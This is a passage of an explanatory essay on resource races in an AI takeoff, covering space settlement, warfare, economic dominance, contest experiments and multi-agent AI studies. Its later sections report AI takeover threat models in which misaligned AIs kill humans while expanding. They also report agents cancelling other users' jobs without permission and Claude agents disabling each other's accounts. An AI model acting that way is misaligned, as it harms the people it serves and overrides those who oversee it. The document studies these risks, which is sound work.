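Extra ships are worth sending only in some circumstances. If one ship is sure to arrive and all ships travel at the same speed, a second adds nothing. In *Space races*, Sandberg finds that sending very large numbers of ships makes sense when most would otherwise be lost, or when rivals have reached the speed limit and chance decides who gets there first. A third case, from Dai, is when ships fight over the target on arrival.

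Another participant in the 2026 exchange had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question the year before, this participant put the chance at about 30%, citing the poor returns to speed, the difficulty of quickly using up a star's long-term energy, and the likelihood that settlers could reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops. The participant was less sure about travel between galaxies and the effect of sending more and more ships to win each system, and thought there were no strong arguments yet on either side. That is a fair description, since the 30% is one person's judgement and Dai's objection concerns the part of the problem that nobody has worked out.

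A race could also waste resources by pushing rivals to use them too early. The universe is cooling, and the colder it gets, the more computation a given amount of energy can support. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. If that is right, rivals who rushed to use up their stars for fear of losing them would waste far more than rivals who burned half of their stars to travel faster. How much reason they have to fear this depends on whether anyone can take a star from its owner.

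### War between settled systems

Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between two civilizations, one controlling the whole Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have the most advanced technology that the known laws of physics allow. He considers three weapons and concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage against all of them.

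The first is a laser. An attacker that combined the light of a great many stars might put 10³⁵ watts on a target a few hundred kilometres across, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The beam travels at the speed of light, so it gives no warning. But if the target is 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker has to aim using light that left it 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can still hit a star, because a star's path is predictable, but it will almost certainly miss a habitat that has changed course at random a few times in those five million years.

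Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can carry sensors and correct their aim as they approach. A defender who saw one leave Andromeda at 0.9*c* would have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and would only need to blind its sensors and push it off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by over 30,000 kilometres. That push takes far less energy than accelerating the projectile to its speed.

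An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, with its engines pointed at the defender and visible for thousands of years. Any ships that survived would face a defender with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use up more resources in the war than it could gain, so even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by staying at home.

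Hanson also assumed that even moderately developed oases could repel invaders using few resources, though he thought long-range weapons might be able to destroy them. Sandberg treats claims as secure because an owner who is about to lose a star can burn it first, leaving the invader with nothing. This deters an invader who wants the star's resources, but not one with locust-like values.

Defence uses up resources even if nobody attacks. The safest civilization Millidge describes takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of wandering habitats, so that bombarding it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Spreading out makes it less efficient and prevents it from ever gathering its computers into one dense, fast-thinking centre. Millidge expects the military effort itself to take a fairly small fraction of the defender's resources, much less than the half that two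 equal sides devote to arms in Hirshleifer's model. But he does not calculate the fraction, and it does not include the losses from spreading out.

Defenders also have less of an advantage when the two sides are closer together. Between neighbouring stars, attackers aim lasers using information that is years or centuries old instead of millions of years old, defenders get less warning of projectiles, and the surroundings are more cluttered. Millidge thinks defenders would still have a small advantage. Rivals in a takeoff would start even closer together, inside one solar system, with most of their industry on or near a planet whose orbit anyone can predict. His case for defence is therefore weakest when the racers would be making their first claims. Greenblatt's 80% estimate that space favours defenders seems reasonable for settled galaxies, but Millidge's analysis supports it much less for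 the early years of a race.

Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, concludes that war would probably waste few of the universe's resources in the long run. Whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it, so the division of the universe would depend almost entirely on a land grab lasting a few million years. But if latecomers can't take a galaxy from its first settlers, each racer has more reason to spend whatever it takes to arrive first. People who own nothing when the settling ends would also have no later chance to win a share by force.

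Some dangers remain even where defenders have the advantage. A surprise attack could cripple a young civilization still clustered around its stars. An attacker that hated its neighbour might bombard it for millions of years, regardless of the resources this used up. Millidge also leaves out spying, alliances and most kinds of sabotage, any of which could let an attacker avoid the long journey that gives defenders their advantage.

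Vacuum decay would be worse, if it is possible, because no one could see it coming or block it. The risk would grow with the number of independent owners able to cause it. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting it off, the galaxy would face about a 10% chance of destruction every century. The owners would need common rules to prevent this, and *Space races* warns that they must be in place before the settlers are too far apart to enforce them.

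## How much the leaders could take, and what leaving a share would cost them

A race into space could use up very few resources and still leave the rest of humanity with almost nothing, because the winners might keep everything they reached. How much they could keep depends on how far they pull ahead before the shares become fixed. Whether they would leave anything for others depends partly on how much they would lose by it. A single winner would lose very little, but one of several rivals might lose a great deal.

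### Why a small lead can grow

Tom Davidson asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether one country could dominate the world just by growing faster, without attacking anyone. It could not under ordinary exponential growth. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow by 3% a year, American output will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

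Advanced AI could change this because a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work and so produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest. Davidson adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in output. Suppose the leader's output at time *t* is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a fixed future date. A follower goes through the same stages one year later, so its output is 1/(*T* + 1 − *t*). The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is then 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises as *t* approaches *T*.

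| Years left before *T* | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 times | 92% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 times | 99% |

The follower has done nothing wrong and is still exactly one year behind. A year simply comes to contain much more growth.

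The formula gives infinite output at *T*, which is impossible, and in the last row the leader's output doubles in under two days. But the follower would fall far behind even with much slower growth. If growth levelled off at one doubling a month, a follower one year behind would be twelve doublings behind, with about a four-thousandth of the leader's output.

A limit on total output would let a follower catch up with the leader. Suppose the technology and resources on Earth allow an output of at most 100. The leader reaches that limit first and stops growing, and the follower reaches it a year later. For nearly eleven months of that year, though, the leader produces at least ten times as much as the follower. Whether the lead matters in the long run depends on what the leader does during those months.

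### What holds the leader back

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Under the equation he uses, a country that started with 60% of world output and traded with nobody would reach 99% once its output had grown about 200-fold. Everyone else's output would only have tripled by then.

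A lead in AI might allow one country to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already 25%, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%, close to the 70% that Davidson suggests. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

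No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would hurt. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines a break that cuts everyone's output to a third, but an economy that doubles every two months would recover that loss in just over three months. A leader could also avoid the shock by withdrawing gradually, or could use the threat of a break to get better terms.

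Davidson is most worried by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it, take it apart, steal the plans or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's. Stopping spies and hackers is hard, and stopping sales may be harder, because a country would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable deals. In Davidson's example, American companies would earn the most by having their AI show German factories how to use what they already have, since most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. The first robots that build robots, and their successors, might then be in Germany. Leaving aside its effect on safety, competition among AI developers would help outsiders here, because German firms could keep most of the gains if several developers competed for their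 business, whereas a monopolist could charge them nearly everything the AI was worth.

How much copying would help the followers depends on how good their AI is. Without good AI, engineers who need a year to take apart a foreign robot and build their own version will still need a year, and by then the robot will be obsolete. If their AI is nearly as good as the leader's, they can copy faster as the leader invents faster, and they have a working example to start from. Spying may become less useful, because AI systems would do most of the secret work and few people would know enough to leak it. A six-month lead could therefore be safe from copying during the fastest part of a takeoff but vulnerable before and after it.

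Davidson also considers whether a bloc would fear setting a precedent. In a group of 100 people with equal economies, 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. He thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together anyway, and a single country has a government that can stop half of it from breaking away.

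Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He finds this most likely if an American-led bloc extends its current limits on chip exports, or if a small group seizes power in the leading country and sets out to dominate. The two cases would be very different for outsiders, because voters in a bloc of democracies could still tax the new wealth, while a group that had seized power would no longer answer to most of the people who could make it share.

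### First claims on the solar system

A leader that has outgrown everyone on Earth will eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others will catch up unless it has used its lead to take something they cannot copy. If a country produced 90% of world output when large-scale space industry became possible, and claimed the same share of the solar system's resources, it would keep its 90% share permanently. Davidson leaves open whether it could take more than its proportional share. Other countries would see the danger and might resist by force, but the essay deliberately sets that possibility aside.

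Russia is a partial precedent. It was a modest regional power in the mid-1500s, but by 1900 it had expanded its territory fiftyfold, partly because it had better weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Russia still owes much of its power to that land. A leading country might not even need weapons to expand into space, since nobody lives there. It could come to dwarf every other country without making any of them poorer than before.

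The first big prize would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors could power machines that mine asteroids for material to build more collectors, so the swarm would grow slowly at first and then very fast. In one published plan, gathering the material takes 31 years, and machines mine 99% of it in the last four. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might come to control the Sun's energy, calculates that four years after the swarm starts growing, its collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. A rival that started then would need to invest $40 billion to catch up, 80 times the first mover's $500 million.

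That calculation probably overstates the advantage, because it assumes that the rival's money sat idle for four years. If industry on Earth had been growing just as fast, the rival would have 80 times as much to invest. One reader of the essay argued similarly that no faction with self-replicating machines would wait even a year to use them, just as the United States wouldn't decide not to grow for a century. Davidson, also commenting on the essay, thought growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone got to space.

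Industry on Earth does run out of room, however, and heat may be the first limit. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the planet, the waste heat alone would warm it by tens of degrees, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Industry in space can keep doubling after that. Whoever is already there also has an advantage, because everyone else must still escape Earth's gravity. The owner of a swarm of solar collectors near the Sun could also shade those further out, which might start a race to build ever closer to the Sun, limited only by the heat the machines could survive. A four-year lead may be too much to expect, but at those growth rates even a few months would matter.

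The law would do little to stop any of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but is less clear about what they dig up. The United States lets its companies own what they mine from asteroids. NSS's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025) reports that some governments told the UN's space committee in 2025 that such laws break the treaty, while others defended them. UNOOSA's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025) sets out principles that a UN working group has been drafting, but they would only be recommendations. Marginal Revolution (2026), an economics blog, predicts that ownership on the Moon will come in stages, with countries first tolerating exclusive zones around a company's equipment, then granting long concessions and finally transferable rights, which would make the first to build the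 eventual owner.

A rule that lets a miner own the ore but not the asteroid may also make the race worse, because it rewards taking as much as possible before others do, as it did in the hunting of the plains bison.

### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow everyone else, but that this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then have nearly all the world's intellectual labour but hardly any of its factories, mines and machines, which are worth about $400 trillion. It would have to build more of these than everyone else owned before a rival developed equally good AI.

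Suppose the company begins with $1 trillion of equipment and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the equipment doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. If doubling takes a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, the company has only $1.7 trillion when the monopoly ends. Even monthly doubling would fall short if everyone else's equipment doubled once a year, because their $400 trillion would have grown to about $670 trillion.

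Davidson later decided this was too pessimistic about the company's chances. The race to build equipment should start after rapid software progress ends, when the company's AI would be far better than human level and might design machines that double much faster. A company is also easier to coordinate than a country and less likely to sell a technology that would let others catch up. But it has to rent land, buy parts from suppliers who can demand a large share, and persuade a government to let it build an industrial base that could arm a superpower. The government is probably the biggest obstacle, and if it took over the company instead of restraining it, most people would still be outsiders.

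### The price of sparing Earth

If the leaders can take nearly everything, outsiders depend on what the leaders choose to leave. In the worst case, the leaders are AI systems that nobody controls. Unlimited industrial growth would boil the oceans or use up the planet for materials, and a complete Dyson swarm would take the sunlight, so AI systems with no reason to keep people alive would kill them as a side effect.

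The AIs would not need a strong reason to keep people alive, because doing so would use so few resources. Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the main loss would come from delay. The AIs would have to build a little more slowly, or in different places, while they made sure that people survived. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. At Ord's rate of one part in five billion lost for each year of delay, a month's delay would lose them about one part in 60 billion.

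The solar system is worth almost nothing to a civilization on that scale. With ten billion reachable galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, the civilization would lose one star in 10²¹ by giving up the Sun and its planets forever. The winners need the solar system mainly as a launch site, and only for a short time.

Some ways of keeping people alive would take even fewer resources. The AIs could wreck the planet and house everyone in a shelter, which would hardly slow them down. Or they could scan people's brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt estimates would take about a trillionth of all resources. Preserving the Earth as a living planet would take the most, though probably less than a billionth.

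Greenblatt nevertheless expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that such motives exist and suffice. After allowing for AIs that care much more, or that do not want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. The rest of the 25% comes from deaths during the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead. He calls these low-effort notes, and the numbers are guesses, but they illustrate that survival is far from guaranteed even though keeping everyone alive would take less than a billionth of the available resources.

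Greenblatt lists three reasons AIs might not act on a small motive. They might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss. They might never get round to a goal that mattered so little to them, as often happens in large organisations. Or several AIs might be competing in a huge industrial race and be unable to coordinate to slow it down.

### Why one rival cannot wait alone

Competition means a leader can lose much more by waiting, because its rival may keep growing. Suppose two equal rivals each double their output every two months. If both wait a month to keep the Earth habitable, they still have half each, and the total they can eventually reach shrinks by one part in 60 billion. If only one waits, the other's output grows by a factor of about 1.41, leaving the one that waited with 41% of their combined output and the other with 59%. If they claim space in those proportions,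 the gap is permanent.

A rival that waits a month alone gives up about 17% of what it would have had, roughly ten billion times what it would lose if both rivals waited. The stars would still be there a month later, but the other rival would have taken more of them. The faster the economy grows, the more a rival loses by waiting a month.

| Time for output to double | Final share of a rival that waits one month alone |
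|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% |
| 2 months | 41% |
| 1 month | 33% |
| 1 week | 5% |

Fruit flies make weekly doubling seem more plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that these complicated machines can double their mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. If the group with the slightest lead gets every star, as in Sandberg's example of the groups with 51 and 49 units, a group could lose them all by waiting even a day.

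A rival that waits alone might also give up resources for nothing, because the other could still boil the oceans. So two AIs that both cared enough about humanity to give up a thousandth of their resources could still destroy the Earth, even though an agreement to wait would have required almost no sacrifice from either. A shelter is easier to provide, because one rival can build it without slowing its factories much. Competition is therefore more likely to destroy the Earth than to kill everyone, provided that the rivals do not also fight over the shelter.

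This was a large part of Christiano's disagreement with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them for the matter in their bodies and the energy they live on. By his rough recollection, living things hold only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground, but an indifferent AI would still collect it if the gain was worth the effort. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thought the first would find it easier to remove them than to guard against that forever.

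Christiano replied that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a faint preference for or against doing so would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more on preserving landscapes or honouring gods they do not believe in. He put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50%, whereas he read Soares's post as treating them as nearly certain. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. A society as a whole gains little by developing a few days faster, but one party to a conflict might gain a much larger share.

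Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner can wait without risk from rivals, and whether it leaves anything for humanity depends on whether it cares about people at all. If Christiano is right that several AIs will compete, they may care about people but still not slow down, for fear of falling behind. The best case for people on Earth is either several AIs that can make binding agreements or a single AI that cares about them a little.

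### Whether an AI would pay even a little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thinks AIs wouldn't leave sunlight for the Earth just because it is a small share of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he writes that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for that sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then 170 billion dollars, is 77 dollars, and he doesn't send that much to everyone who would like it. He would spend it on something he wanted. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with even less energy, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that already reaches the Earth.

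This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would leave people alone because space is so big. But it doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument, because he supposes that the AI has some small wish to keep people alive and asks whether that would be enough.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected to that step. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued humanity might still prefer to use the resources for something else every time it had to choose. One part in 60 billion of ten billion galaxies is a sixth of a galaxy, or about 17 billion stars. To leave that share, an AI whose goals grew in proportion to resources would have to value the human race more than everything else it could do with those stars.

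Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that people often have such motives. Even someone who mostly wants to maximize the good in the universe would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. His critics thought advanced AI would be much more like that than like a person.

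If caring means being willing to give up a billionth of its resources, an AI that cares will do so by definition, and the disagreement is about how likely such an AI is. Greenblatt guesses 85%. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in the way people would want, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Even an AI that faintly valued something about humans might keep an improved imitation of them rather than actual humans.

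### What people still have to sell

Leaders who do not care about outsiders might still leave them something to profit from them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the economics of bandits and kings to an AI that is much stronger than people and wants what they produce. If it robs them of everything, they have no reason to produce much next year, so a patient AI does better to tax them.

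Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets each year afterwards from a ruined population, *T* what it gets each year from taxes, and δ the weight it gives to a payoff that arrives next year instead of now. It taxes people if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* at 100, *T* at 60 and *s* at 10, the AI will tax people rather than rob them if it values next year's payoff at least 44% as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI that can live indefinitely to be far more patient than that. In this model, rivalry between AIs helps people because people can move to whichever AI takes least. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might pay them in advance if they could credibly threaten to produce no more than they needed for themselves.

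The weak point is Thompson's assumption about *s*, that a ruined population leaves the AI with less than taxes would have brought in. If the AI can clear people off the land and replace them with robots that yield 80 a year, then *s* is 80, the inequality becomes 20δ ≥ 40, and the AI won't choose to tax people however patient it is. Thompson replies that people would still be worth keeping for the work where their disadvantage is smallest, so that the AI could spend its own effort on harder things. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, arguing that trade benefits both sides as long as both go on existing, but nothing ensures that a worker produces more than the value of the food and land needed to support them. After cars arrived, owners sent many horses to glue factories even though horses could still do some work.

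Both arguments could hold at different times. Early in a takeoff, people would own most of the factories and do much of the physical work, as in Davidson's German example, and rivals would compete to trade with them. Later, when machines could make everything people make, rivals would compete for the land and energy that people were using. Outsiders would do well to get whatever they want in return for their help early, and in a lasting form such as ownership.

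Ownership may not last either. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* points to farmers who forced nomads off their land and landlords who enclosed English commons by force. It argues that property rights tend to give way when someone else can use a resource much more efficiently. AIs could rob people without starting a general scramble, because they could share improvements with one another and so would have little to gain from robbing each other. This weakens the common argument that AIs would respect human property for fear of undermining their own. It also weakens a possible restraint on Davidson's trading blocs, which is the fear of setting a precedent.

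### When the winners are people

Most of these doubts about survival apply to cases where AIs win. People who controlled obedient AI would almost certainly want some other people to exist, and most would probably be reluctant to kill billions of strangers to save a month. In a very optimistic Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst that could happen to the reader is owning a terraformed moon, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

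If one winner owned 1% of the reachable galaxies and gave away a tenth of that, each of eight billion people would get about 125 million stars. One generous winner among many would therefore be enough to make everyone else far richer than anyone is today, even though they would together hold only a thousandth of the reachable galaxies.

A promise of that kind doesn't slow the winner's growth during the race if it falls due afterwards, but giving resources away earlier does. Suppose two rivals start out equal, and one gives away a tenth of the output that it would otherwise reinvest, so that it grows at nine-tenths of the other's rate. By the time the other has doubled 20 times, the giver has doubled 18 times and holds 20% of their combined total. Rivals who mean to be generous therefore have good reason to wait until the shares are settled, but by then nobody may be able to make them keep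 the promise.

People have also shared power because they had to. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can desert them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies and bureaucracies could remove that dependence. Leaders could then keep control without giving anyone anything, so the outsiders' share would depend much more on the leaders' goodwill.

Some winners might not only keep the resources but also kill most other people. A small group with obedient AI and robots would no longer need most other people's work, and it might regard them as competitors for land or as future rebels. It could even tell itself that a smaller population would permanently benefit the survivors. Unlike killing over religion, this would set no obvious precedent for further killing, as long as the survivors agreed to keep their numbers down. One participant in *USD500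 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, an online discussion of this danger, thought that wars or genocides using AI were more likely than a small group killing everyone else. That fits the historical record better, since many regimes have murdered large groups but none has tried to murder nearly everyone.

Being allowed to live is very different from getting a significant share of resources. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares granted that people might get a small future on a spare asteroid, or even around a star of their own, but said this mattered little compared with what happened to the rest of the universe. Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies. Survival is far more likely if the winners are human than if they are indifferent AIs, but human winners have stronger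 reasons than an AI might to worry about what outsiders would do with a large share. A rival power with a tenth of the galaxies might threaten them in a way that people living comfortably on one planet would not.

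## What people and AI agents have done when racing for shared resources

The contest formulas assume that each racer spends only as much as is profitable. In laboratory experiments, where economists set the value of the prize and record every bid, people usually spend more.

### Paying too much to win

In the first such experiment, in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8 under Tullock's formula with *r* at 1. The predicted spending was $2 each, but the average was significantly higher. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments and found significant overspending in 28, with a median excess of 72%. At that rate, two players together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of half.

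Overspending gets worse with more players. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The last column shows the effect on the prize.

| Players | Share of the prize they should burn | Excess spending | Share they burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Four players together paid more than the prize was worth, and nine paid almost three times as much. Overspending also rises with the number of contestants in pooled analyses of the same 30 experiments, described in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024).

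Confusion may explain part of the excess. People who bid more or less at random will bid higher if they have more to bid with. Sheremeta tested this by having groups of four compete for 120 points, with either 40 or 60 points each to spend. The predicted bid was 22.5 in both cases. People with 40 points bid 21.0 on average, so their groups spent the equivalent of 70% of the prize. People with 60 points bid 29.3, or 98% of the prize per group. Some people also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it.

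Racers who behaved like this could waste more than half of the combined resources in a single race, though no more than they already held. Racers who value a prize only for its resources would waste at most half.

People also overspend in live bidding, where they can see the bids rise and choose to stop. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds against each other or against trained AI agents. The higher bidder in each round won 100 points, but both players paid their last bids. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so both players have a reason to keep bidding. The typical pair's winning bid averaged 50. In 14.2% of pairs it averaged more than 100, so both the winner and the loser lost points on average.

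Rivals' bids explain only part of this. Just over half of the points the typical participant added to the price came from raising a bid that was already the highest.

Only 14.9% of human pairs finished with both players in profit, some by taking turns winning with low bids. When one player was an AI agent, the figure fell to 5.1%. Ferraz and Houf had trained the agents on the bids of 206 human pairs. Both players had profited in only 28 of those pairs, so the agents had few examples of cooperation to copy. Ferraz and Houf warn that this result applies to their agents, not to machines in general.

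People waste less under some conditions. According to Sheremeta, they bid less when they have earned the money, and their bids come closer to the formula when the players share the prize in proportion to their bids. Two people who can talk usually agree to bid almost nothing. Others toss a coin, even when one of them is stronger or nothing obliges the loser to accept the result. In Dai's button game, a coin toss could replace a 40% chance of ruin only if B could bind itself not to press the button. The people who tossed a coin often accepted the result without being bound to it, though the loser gave up only a few dollars.

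### Sharing a pool

People who take too much from a shared pool, such as a fishery or a forest, shrink what there is to take, whereas competing in a contest leaves the prize intact. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied whether people can restrain themselves without an outside authority in *Covenants with and without a Sword*.

Eight people each had 10 or 25 tokens in every round. They could put them into a private investment with a fixed return or into a common pool, where each extra token lowered the return on all the others. The best total for the group was 36 tokens in the pool. If *X* is the total, the group's gain over the private investment is proportional to

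*X*(72 − *X*)

The gain is largest, at 1,296, when people put in 36 tokens in total. If each person looked after only their own returns, they would each put in 8 tokens, or 64 in total, and the gain would be 512, or 39% of the maximum. At 72 tokens there would be no gain left.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the results. These are for groups with 25 tokens each.

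| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain, after fees and fines |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% |
| Fine each other without talking | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 90% |

Without talking, the groups did worse than selfish players were predicted to do. A steady 68 tokens in the pool would produce the same 21%.

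The groups that could talk worked out the best total and agreed on each person's share, though nobody enforced these agreements. Groups that met again scolded whoever had cheated, without knowing who it was. In a later experiment, telling people the best total improved only the next round. Ostrom concludes that talk also builds trust.

People who could fine each other but not talk ended up poorer, because they punished each other so often that fees and fines wiped out the gain. The last row covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in which talking helped with or without fines, but fines did not raise yields even when people could talk. The evidence that communication prevents waste is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment does.

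Restraint was harder for people who could take more. Groups that could talk repeatedly got 99% of the possible gain when each member had 10 tokens, but 73% when each had 25. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chain saws. In a fast takeoff, competitors' ability to take resources would keep growing.

These people earned $15 to $25 for about an hour, had equal resources and played with the same group in the next round. Developers dividing up the solar system might get only one round, and scolding a developer that had already taken an asteroid belt would not get it back.

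### AI agents with a common resource

AI agents would probably do much of the planning and bargaining in a fast takeoff. Agents acting for different people already share budgets, calendars and code, often badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs.

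| Who did the work | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, unable to communicate | 7% | 2% |

The figures are shares of the most valuable work the budget allowed. The teams lost most of that value without racing to grab the budget. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, but runs where this happened usually scored higher.

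The teams improved considerably when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, giving each agent stricter booking instructions was enough to raise the Opus teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Separate agents therefore need a common plan but not a common owner. The experiment is weaker evidence about racing, because nobody had told the agents to beat each other.

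Identical agents can also waste a resource by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents completed an average of 6.00 jobs with one model and 5.04 with another, out of a possible eight. Giving each agent a different number raised both averages to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered the first model's average and raised the second's only slightly, so the agents needed something to tell them apart as well as information.

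Open conflict can start by accident. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), describes three Claude agents working on one software project with incompatible instructions. None knew about the others. When changes interfered with their tasks, the agents assumed the obstruction was deliberate and began disabling each other's accounts.

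AI agents often overuse resources that have to grow back. In GovSim, a widely used simulation, language models share a resource such as a fishery and lose it if they take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups fail to preserve it. Letting the agents write their own rules and vote on them can help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), this raised the survival rate of whole groups by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five agents. Space has plenty of energy, but rivals who expect the loser to be wiped out may behave more like the groups that were short of fish.

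Most of these experiments give every agent the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested unequal power in a game with four agents and a pool of $120. Whatever the agents leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120, so together they can take $60 a round indefinitely. In one version, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. Across six models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs with equal agents, 47% with a boss, and 23% with a king.

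The kings hurt themselves too, since a king that left half of the pool could have kept taking from it. Thompson's model predicts that a patient ruler will tax people instead of robbing them, but most of these kings robbed. Borah ran each version only five times per model, and several of the models are now old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unequal rivals waste less. They do in Tullock's contests, where the weaker side gives up, but in a shared pool nobody can stop a dominant player from taking too much.

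### Races that trade safety for speed

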